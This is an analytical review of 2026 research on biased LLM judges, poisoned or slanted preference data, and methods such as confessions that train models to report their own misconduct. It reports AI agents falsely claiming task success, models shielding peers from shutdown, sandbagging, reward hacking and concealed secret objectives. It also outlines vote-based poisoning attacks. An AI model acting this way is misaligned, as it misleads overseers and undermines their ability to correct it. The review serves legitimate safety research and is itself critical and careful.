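In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 responses to prompts from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard and from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The responses were split equally among clearly safe answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals and openly harmful answers. Three open models judged each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. The neutral prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the others added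 that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

On the safety benchmarks, the judges' verdicts changed most for the subtly harmful responses. One such response explained which household chemicals give off toxic vapour when mixed, but left out the warnings. The table shows the percentage of these responses that each judge called unsafe.

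| Benchmark and judge | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

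The largest shift on these two benchmarks was DeepSeek-R1's fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, a drop of about 15 responses out of 150. It occurred under the promise of deployment, which made the same judge slightly stricter on WildGuard.

Gupta and colleagues predicted that judges would be lenient when low scores threatened the graded model, especially with permanent shutdown, and strict when high scores would put it in front of millions of people. A judge protecting the model should react most to shutdown, but on HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 reacted least to shutdown and most to deployment, where nothing threatens the model. A judge that favoured the model might be lenient in that case too, because a high score is the better result for the model under all three prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate favouritism from a general drift toward "safe". It also had no control prompt with a similar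 sentence but no stakes, so the extra text alone may have caused some of the change.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper counts combinations in which nothing changed as lenient. It reports 58 lenient results among 72 combinations of judge, safety benchmark, response type and prompt, and a probability below 0.001 of getting that many by chance. The detailed tables show fewer unsafe verdicts in 46 combinations, more in 16 and no change in 10, so including the unchanged combinations gives 56 lenient results rather than 58. In six of those 10, the number of unsafe verdicts could not have fallen, because the judge called none of the responses unsafe under the neutral prompt.

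A split of 46 to 16 is still lopsided, but the test assumes that the combinations are independent, and they aren't. Each neutral result is the baseline for three comparisons, so if it happens to be high, all three look lenient. The average shifts are also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and prompt, while the detailed tables give 0.3 to 2.6. On MT-Bench, which the count leaves out, judges were usually more lenient toward flawed answers, but every added prompt made every judge more likely to call a refusal unsafe.

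Only DeepSeek-R1 produced visible reasoning. Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search and found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments under the added prompts, although the tables list only about 3,460 such judgments. They conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But a keyword search can miss paraphrases. This search may also have been faulty, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and it would be surprising if thousands of discussions of dangerous requests contained none of them.

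The three judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and colleagues left tests of frontier models to future work, and current judges might respond quite differently.

### Work labelled as the judge's own

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be good. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same models then rated the selections. Nobody wrote any stories, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The models' tastes still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

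Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The remaining advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

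In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection labelled either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points relative to the other label, while actual authorship made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Most both raised their ratings under the "own" label and lowered them under the other, but GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other.

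The figure for authorship is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chae and colleagues deliberately paired selections that the judge rated almost equally without labels, which removed most of any authorship effect in advance. The better evidence is that false labels worked as well as true ones, so the judges didn't need to recognise their own work to favour it.

The label also affected ratings of research proposals. On a ten-point scale, it raised the overall score by 0.20 and increased the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. Favoritism toward the judge's own proposal would not explain the lower feasibility score. The label may instead change what the judge expects the proposal to be like.

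*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that stating who wrote a piece of insecure code hardly affected its average risk score. Each judge's average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. This contradicts the 0.43-point difference less than it appears to, since 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10.

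In their experiments, the position of the work in the conversation mattered much more. GPT-5 wrote repairs for software bugs and then rated them. When its code appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, it rated a working repair above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated code from its own previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% when the experimenters inserted GPT-5's code into the conversation as if Claude had written it. In another setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions when the code was presented as the judge's own earlier work.

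Actual authorship therefore mattered, but only when the conversation also presented the work as the judge's own. Khullar and colleagues compare this to people who defend a decision because they have already committed to it. A model might do the same because it has an interest in looking competent, or merely because it has learned to continue conversations consistently. Developers can avoid most of the problem by moving the work to a new conversation, but they are unlikely to notice the problem if they test the judge only on other models' work.

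Other evidence on whether judges favour their own unlabelled work is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tries to separate this bias from ability and still finds the bias in several strong judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) finds none in the one model that judged its own summaries, but its design could not have detected a small effect.

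Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, had twelve models grade themselves and one another. On questions with known answers from the benchmark TruthfulQA, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.90 with the scores their peers gave them and at 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, because each peer score is an average over 11 judges, whereas each self-score comes from a single judge that may be unusually strict or generous.

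### An agent's account of its own success

AI agents also report on the tasks they carry out. An airline's agent may say it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. If the agent learns from a judge's verdicts, it gains whenever the judge believes a false report.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people had checked each record independently, and two senior reviewers had settled any disagreements. The judges saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one for the strongest.

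The imbalance varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 31% of failed runs and rejected 3% of successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall accuracy at 89.7%, accepted 11% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. On 284 hard cases, mostly runs that the human annotators had disagreed about, its accuracy dropped to 69.7%, the same score a judge would get by always answering "fail".

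Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts. Using different screenshots changed 5 to 7%, no more than the 6 to 9% that changed when the same judge ran again. The judges clearly relied on the text, but removing it also lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points. When Sun and colleagues removed only the agent's thoughts and kept its actions, 11.6% of verdicts changed. That figure is closer to a measure of how much the agent's own account affects the verdict.

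In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false claims of success. The agent claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed customer-service runs. With the agent's closing message hidden, the best of five judges rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When that judge could read the message, it scored 58%. The closing message is therefore only part of the problem, since the judge was often wrong even without it.

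A small test by Advani gives more direct evidence that wording matters. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in the style of a confident success changed 20 to 25% of verdicts. Judges also did little better than chance on a second set of tasks, in which agents wrote no closing message. There they tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if none of the actions had changed anything.

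False announcements made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Being able to check may have reduced false announcements, much as repeat measurements made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. However, telecom is only one type of task and may differ from the others in other ways.

Adding more judges does little to correct the leniency. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among three top judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same runs. Peer prediction would reward these shared errors.

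### A false note from an expert

Judges can also be too ready to believe that an agent has failed. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, search databases and inspect the agent's files. They first recorded each judge's majority verdict over three runs. They then repeated the evaluation with a note that attributed the opposite verdict to a confident domain expert, so the note was false whenever the judge had been right.

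The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. On the fifth, a set of software repairs called SWE-bench Verified, false claims of success had the larger effect.

These results can be reconciled with the leniency toward agents. A judge might believe the agent by default but defer to the note, which came from an outside expert, when the two disagree. The method of counting may also contribute, because a false claim of success could overturn a correct verdict only if the judge had already recognised the run as a failure, despite anything the agent said. The comparison therefore left out the failures that had fooled the judge from the start.

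In 67% of the wrong reversals by one of the two Claude judges and 75% of those by the other, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then changed its verdict to match the note. Brown and colleagues also tried notes that named a source but made no claim. These had about the same effect as unrelated text of the same length, so the effect came from the claim itself. The experiment on retraining and shutdown had no such control.

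For one judge, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced wrong reversals from 18% to 5%. But with the warning, notes corrected only 12% of the judge's mistaken verdicts, down from 30%.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) found that six judges also rated the same answer differently when they could see what other participants in a discussion had said. Some judges' ratings shifted one way and some the other. If the judges had shared an interest in the outcome, their ratings would more likely have shifted in the same direction.

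### Interest, suggestibility and reluctance to cause harm

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models misrepresented the performance of other models to save them from shutdown, especially when the other models had cooperated with them before. A replication confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and found similar leniency toward human colleagues who might lose their jobs.

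The similar treatment of humans is evidence against a special loyalty among AI models. It fits a more general reluctance to cause harm, which could also explain leniency when low scores lead to retraining or shutdown. That reluctance doesn't explain leniency when high scores lead to deployment, since passing an unsafe model could expose millions of people to it. Suggestibility fits the expert's notes better, because the judges gave way to claims in both directions and had nothing to gain from either.

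A clearer test of interest would reverse the stakes. Højmark and colleagues did this with invented documents about what a grader rewards, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Experimenters could similarly tell a judge that high scores lead to shutdown. A judge that scores to protect the graded model would become stricter, while one that is lenient whenever an evaluation sounds important would not. Reluctance to cause harm would also make the judge stricter, so the experimenters would need to vary who suffers the consequences. If the judge protected its own copies but not a rival company's model or a human colleague, self-interest would be the better explanation.

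None of these experiments includes both changes. Explaining their results requires only the weakest of the three senses in which a model can have a stake, a trained tendency that acts like an interest. More training may be enough to correct the leniency toward agents. Sun and colleagues trained a judge specifically to catch false successes, and it accepted 14% of failed runs and rejected 15% of successful ones. These error rates are nearly equal, but the judge's overall accuracy of 85.6% was still below that of the best commercial judges.

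Developers can take some precautions without knowing why a judge is biased. They can hide the consequences of the verdict, remove authorship labels and start a new conversation for each evaluation. The agent's account is harder to remove, because judges become less accurate without it. It is safer to check the agent's claims directly where possible, for example by looking in the database for a refund the agent reported.

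## Experiments on slanted preference data

A rater's choice between two answers records which one the rater preferred but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to mention a certain brand, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to give higher scores to answers that mention it, even if no rater cares about the brand. In RLHF, the answers usually come from the model being trained, so that model's tendencies determine which features correlate with quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how much a bias can grow this way.

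### Honest raters and a biased model

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give either good answers with a bias, the repeated use of the word "AI", or bad answers without it. The difference in quality was extreme, because the training examples without the word told users to do harmful things. The model gave biased answers far more often when a prompt contained the common phrase "can you".

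RLHF then went ahead as usual. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. As a check, 20 people picked the best and worst answers for 1,000 prompts.

| Best answer | Worst answer | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Unbiased | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Unbiased | Biased | 0.12% | 1.31% |
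| Biased | Biased | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in a similar test, the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time.

Training against this reward model raised the share of biased answers from 0.194 to 1.00. Direct preference optimisation had the same result. Leaving the model unchanged and keeping the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

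Hahm and colleagues repeated the sampling test with nine other biases:

- propaganda for sexism (the claim that women are superior), populism or militarism
- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike
- self-preservation, requests for more resources, and attempts by the model to improve its own reasoning

All nine became more common as the number of samples grew. Answers that promoted Nike beat answers that didn't in 39.10% of pairs and lost in 0.16%. The annotator with shares in a shoe company would therefore not need to misreport anything if she could influence the model before the raters saw its answers.

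### The link between quality and bias

In a control experiment where the biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the biased answer won 5.74% of pairs and lost 9.21%, and the bias did not grow. When biased answers were only slightly better, they won 22.56% and lost 0.66%, and keeping the best of 16 raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2%. A small advantage matters this much because a narrow win counts the same as a wide one in a comparison.

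Sampling with a reward model that doesn't favor the bias can still increase it. Hahm and colleagues sampled with four independent reward models, all of which usually scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. The bias still increased because the biased answers were better.

In a version of the experiment without the "can you" trigger, 45.4% of single answers were biased. The share rose to 65.0% when the scorer picked the best of two answers, 81.6% for the best of four, and 97.2% for the best of 16. A scorer that always picked a biased answer when one was available would have reached 70% (1 − 0.546²) for the best of two and 91% for the best of four.

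The slanted comparisons can also increase bias in models without the flaw. Hahm and colleagues used them to train reward models for two ordinary models, whose quality had no link to the bias. The share of biased answers rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, measured at the point in training when answer quality was highest. These increases are far smaller than the rise to 100%, which suggests that most of that rise depended on the flaw in the model. When Hahm and colleagues mixed slanted pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the bias began to grow once those pairs made up 5% of the data.

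### Repairs and their cost

One possible fix is to collect new comparisons from the trained model, retrain the reward model and start again. This hardly helped for the first three rounds. By the fifth, the bias grew much more slowly, because nearly all the new answers contained it and comparing two biased answers can't teach the reward model to favor the bias. Pairs in which only the winner was biased had fallen from 41.21% of the data to 16.88%. However, the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

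Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. WARM averages several reward models, InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict preferences, and RRM adds artificial pairs in which the loser is an answer to another prompt. The win rate below is measured against the model before RLHF, so 0.5 would mean no improvement.

| Reward model | Highest share of biased answers | Win rate reached |
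|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.0 | above 0.9 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The trade-off is probably due in part to the experiment's design. The model had learned to give bad answers whenever it left out the bias, so there were few good unbiased answers to reward. A model that often gave good answers without the bias should be easier to fix.

Detection was also unreliable. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers fell into two distinct groups, one with higher rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and only two for a normal one, but 28 of those 50 didn't contain the trigger.

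The experimenters put the bias into the model, and the results give no evidence that the model was trying to protect it. The study shows that a bias can persist and grow even when the ratings are honest. Hahm and colleagues do not establish whether ordinary training links bias to quality strongly enough for this to happen.

Two experiments from 2024 found harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. Williams and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. The risk became practical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on user ratings. Later work has looked for training signals that don't rely on a rater's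 approval. Qiu, Carroll and Allen found in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) that LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, and proposed peer prediction instead.

### People who change their answers to teach an AI

Some people change their behaviour when they know that an AI will learn from it. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision making* reports that people who knew their choices would train an AI changed them so that the AI would learn to make fair offers. They did so whether or not they could benefit from the AI later. There were five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to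 WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

These participants had a stake in the broad sense, since they cared about what the AI would do to other people. Paying them for accuracy would not solve the problem, because they were already willing to give up money to teach the AI. Developers also cannot simply keep quiet about the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose such training and ask for consent, which may change how people behave and who takes part.

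People also reward models' bad behaviour in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a logged conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. The user may not have been thinking about training, but a developer who trained a model on such feedback would still reinforce the behaviour.

### A few hundred votes

Early experiments on poisoned preference data gave the attacker access to the dataset. *SAFER* (2025) summarises results from 2024 in which attacks succeeded by inserting 0.5% of harmful data or flipping 0.3% of the labels. An ordinary user has less power and can only send prompts and vote on the model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and votes are enough for an attack to work.

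The experiments mostly used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from a simulated attacker. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented creature 5% of the time in multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's method. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

The false facts mostly did not carry over to open questions. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them from the attacker, the model reverted to what it had learned before. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code carried over much more often. With the original 200 votes, the model left out a security check in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour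 something it already does than to make it contradict something it has learned.

The number of votes from the attacker mattered more than their share of the data. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 of these votes still produced a success rate of 73% when Hillel and colleagues mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ratings. The ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, so they did little to counteract the attacker's.

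A real attacker might find this harder, because the ordinary ratings came from a public dataset and a company could limit how many votes it accepts from one account. The training method also matters. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues report only 11% for the invented creature in multiple-choice questions, although they call the effects comparable.

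Developers can also try to remove the most damaging votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes discarding the $K$ pairs with the most influence on training, or giving them less weight, and proves bounds on the remaining bias if the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels. The developer has to guess $K$, and discarding honestly labeled pairs introduces bias too.

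### When bad raters move the consensus

The social network X uses ratings to decide which fact-checking notes to show under posts. Its Community Notes algorithm tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its political slant. It predicts each rating as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $i_u$ is how generous rater $u$ is, $i_n$ is how helpful note $n$ is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are their political leanings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term explains their ratings and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. X publishes a note only if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated slant is small.

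In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down any note they thought helpful enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes.

The failure was sudden because the algorithm drops raters who often disagree with its final decisions. This filter worked well while fewer than 10% of raters were bad. Above about 12%, the bad raters changed the final decisions, so they no longer stood out. They didn't need to coordinate to do this. Raters who coordinated against notes with a particular slant could suppress those notes when they made up 5 to 20% of all raters.

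In the simulations at this scale, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's own formula, and real raters may be less predictable.

### Choosing who rates what

Whoever assigns the rating work can slant the data even if every rating is honest. Suppose Alice is strict about health advice and Bob is strict about politics. A manager who wants a cautious chatbot gives Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones, and a manager who wants a less cautious one swaps them. Both raters do the same amount of work under either assignment.

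*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used existing ratings of chatbot safety to test how the choice of who rates which answers affects a trained model. Each of 104 people rated three answers, which an algorithm assigned based on their earlier ratings. When the answers were assigned to produce strict ratings, the trained model flagged 72.37% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 15.64% when the assignment ignored past ratings. With a different selection of answers, the figures were only 5.02% and 0%.

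On ratings of hazards in video clips, the algorithm could raise the model's scores by 3.58 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.46, a gap of about 7 points between the two models. That gap fell to 2.76 points when a rule that ignored the ratings fixed half of the assignments in advance. A developer could adopt this precaution without collecting more ratings or knowing what the manager wants.

### Measured damage and the worst cases

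In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, one labeller ruins the result by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody else. The votes for false facts worked for a similar reason, because the other raters gave no feedback about the invented creature. An interested group must make up a much larger share of the raters when honest raters judge the same question. In the shoe example, where honest raters choose the shareholder's brand 40% of the time, the brand wins a majority only if more than one in six raters always choose it. A share of bad raters that is safe for a whole dataset may therefore distort the results on a subject that few people rate.

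The measured damage was also narrower than in the theorem, where total welfare falls almost to zero. Hillel and colleagues' models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. But a guarantee about average performance may not rule out narrow damage. If one question in 1,000 concerns the shareholder's brand and the model gets all of those wrong, its average reward falls by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mandal and colleagues' bounds for corrupted data limit this kind of average loss, so they could hold even if the shareholder got everything she wanted. An and Du point out more generally that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic about realistic data and too optimistic about what happens when people adapt.

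Strategyproof rules give raters a reason to be honest, so they would not have prevented the bias that Hahm and colleagues measured in raters who were already honest. Nor would they prevent bias from slanted assignments of raters to pairs of answers, for which Liu and colleagues prove a worst case. In the smallest example, 27 people rank answers A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 15 votes to 12. If each person judges only one pair, with nine people judging each, then for a certain mix of rankings a manager who knew them all could assign people so that any or all of the three results were reversed, each by 6 votes to 3. In the experiments, the algorithm that made the assignments had to predict people's judgments from their earlier ones, and its influence ranged from a few points to most of the model's decisions.

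## Experiments in training models to report truthfully

A developer who suspects that slanted data have made a chatbot favour one brand could ask the chatbot whether it does. The answer would help only if the model could describe its own behaviour accurately and did so honestly. Researchers have measured how well models do this by default and tried several ways of training them to do it better.

### What models say about themselves

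In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) put 300 questions about habits such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers to models from 17 developers. Each model answered every question 30 times. The answers were consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample on the same traits.

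The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though models that called themselves wordy didn't write noticeably longer answers.

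Three LLM judges also rated the responses. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked self-descriptions only against LLM judges could therefore think they were accurate when people would disagree. But on the other four traits, self-descriptions didn't consistently match the judges' ratings better than people's. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. With five traits, chance alone would produce a difference this large on at least one about one time in five.

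*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models for more specific predictions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across nine evaluations, predictions based on a description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' predictions were just as accurate (0.28) when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better (0.53). The predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants tend to behave, but little about how each model differs. The models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were also 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic agent.

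A model has an easier task when it reports what it has just done, because it can look back at the record. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the final reports of 44 model versions after tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions. Agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict in about 83% of their reports, and agents that cheated mentioned it in about 51%. Many models therefore disclose such problems even without special training.

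### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

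Suppose a model has earned 1 point by cheating on a coding test. If it admits this, it keeps the point and can earn another for the confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

A false denial can also earn the second point if the judge accepts it. Let $q$ be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial and $p$ the chance that it verifies a true admission. A true admission earns $p$ on average and a false denial earns $q$, so if the judge accepts half of false denials, honesty earns more when $p$ is above 0.5.

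Barak and colleagues expect $p$ to be high even when the original task is hard. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating is the better choice when it writes the answer. But a model that has cheated can easily show how, and a judge can check one stated fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults. The argument depends on this advantage lasting. If models learned to lie so well that 95% of false denials passed, judges would have to verify more than 95% of true admissions.

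To test the argument, OpenAI trained a model against a weak judge that couldn't count well. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge missed more and more of the violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all its violations. Apparently, even a weak judge could recognise a violation once a confession identified where it was.

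OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If it broke instructions 40% of the time, for instance, it failed to confess 11% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion.

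Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to state that the misbehavior broke an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which measured deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model had read that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to wrong answers but didn't say it had given them to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but an overseer would still want to know the motive, because without it deliberate underperformance looks like ordinary error.

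Confessions can also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. If a chatbot's advice favours one shoe company and no instruction mentions brands, the chatbot could truthfully report that it followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues think that a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal such unexpected problems. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, though some of the datasets measured the influence of hints and biases rather than wrongdoing. However, confessions still work when a model answers without writing out any reasoning.

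### Admitting small lies and revealing secret goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half of the conversations and falsely in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The method, called self-report fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate these examples and uses no reward.

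The tests were much longer tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a secret objective and told it to keep this confidential. In one, an agent arranging travel for a conference had to book only American Airlines flights, though they were far more expensive. Li and colleagues questioned the model afterwards and scored its answers by F1, which is 1 if the model admits to every secret objective and never to one it doesn't have. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model scored 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. When the system prompt also supplied a cover story, the trained model still revealed as much as before in three of the four tasks.

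Training the model to lie was essential. When Li and colleagues trained a version only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation, it revealed no details of its secret objectives in any task. Instructing the model to lie during training partly restored the effect. In another variation, where the questions were so hard that the model was confidently wrong, training worked much better when the admissions matched the model's beliefs than when they matched the truth.

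Some of the effect may come from disobedience. A model that reveals its secret objective is breaking a system instruction, and after the training, GPT-4.1 followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but wasn't the main cause. They also note that the model could read its objective in the prompt. A model might be unable to describe a goal it picked up in training, and the poor self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found make this a serious concern.

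### Does confession training teach honesty?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's training made its model more honest. Marks argues that such training can correct lying only when the model would otherwise have lied, as the experiment with ready-made false answers suggests. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without this training, and nothing in its training tasks clearly encouraged false confessions, so it may only have learned to write more thorough confessions.

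Marks also questions whether models treat a separate output differently from their ordinary answers. Marks's group trained models to make only honest statements in a marked section of the response. This worked no better than training them to be honest in general, and the models told the same lies in the marked section as in their ordinary answers.

Gabriel Wu and Boaz Barak, who worked on confessions at OpenAI, replied that the judge in their evaluations had quite different instructions from the one used in training. The model therefore couldn't have improved just by learning what one grader liked, and Marks accepted this. But Wu also reported that even before training, the model hadn't deliberately left anything out of its confessions. That supports Marks's explanation, since training had no deliberate concealment to remove. Wu agreed that thoroughness might account for the gains, but he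 didn't rule out greater honesty.

Wu's best counterexample was the word-counting experiment, in which a model that had learned to cheat still became more candid. Nobody had repeated it without the confession reward. Barak expected that confessions would stay about as accurate as they were at the start if the reward were removed. Marks thought they might improve anyway, as the model became more familiar with its way of cheating. Without this comparison, the experiment is good evidence that a model can cheat and confess at the same time, but weaker evidence that the reward caused the confessions.

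*Split Personality Training* (2026), a project led by Florian Dietz, separates the two outputs more completely. It trains an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays inactive while the model does its main task. Training the persona therefore can't change how the model behaves on that task. Dietz reports that the persona identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had trained to resist detection.

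### Agents that report their own misconduct

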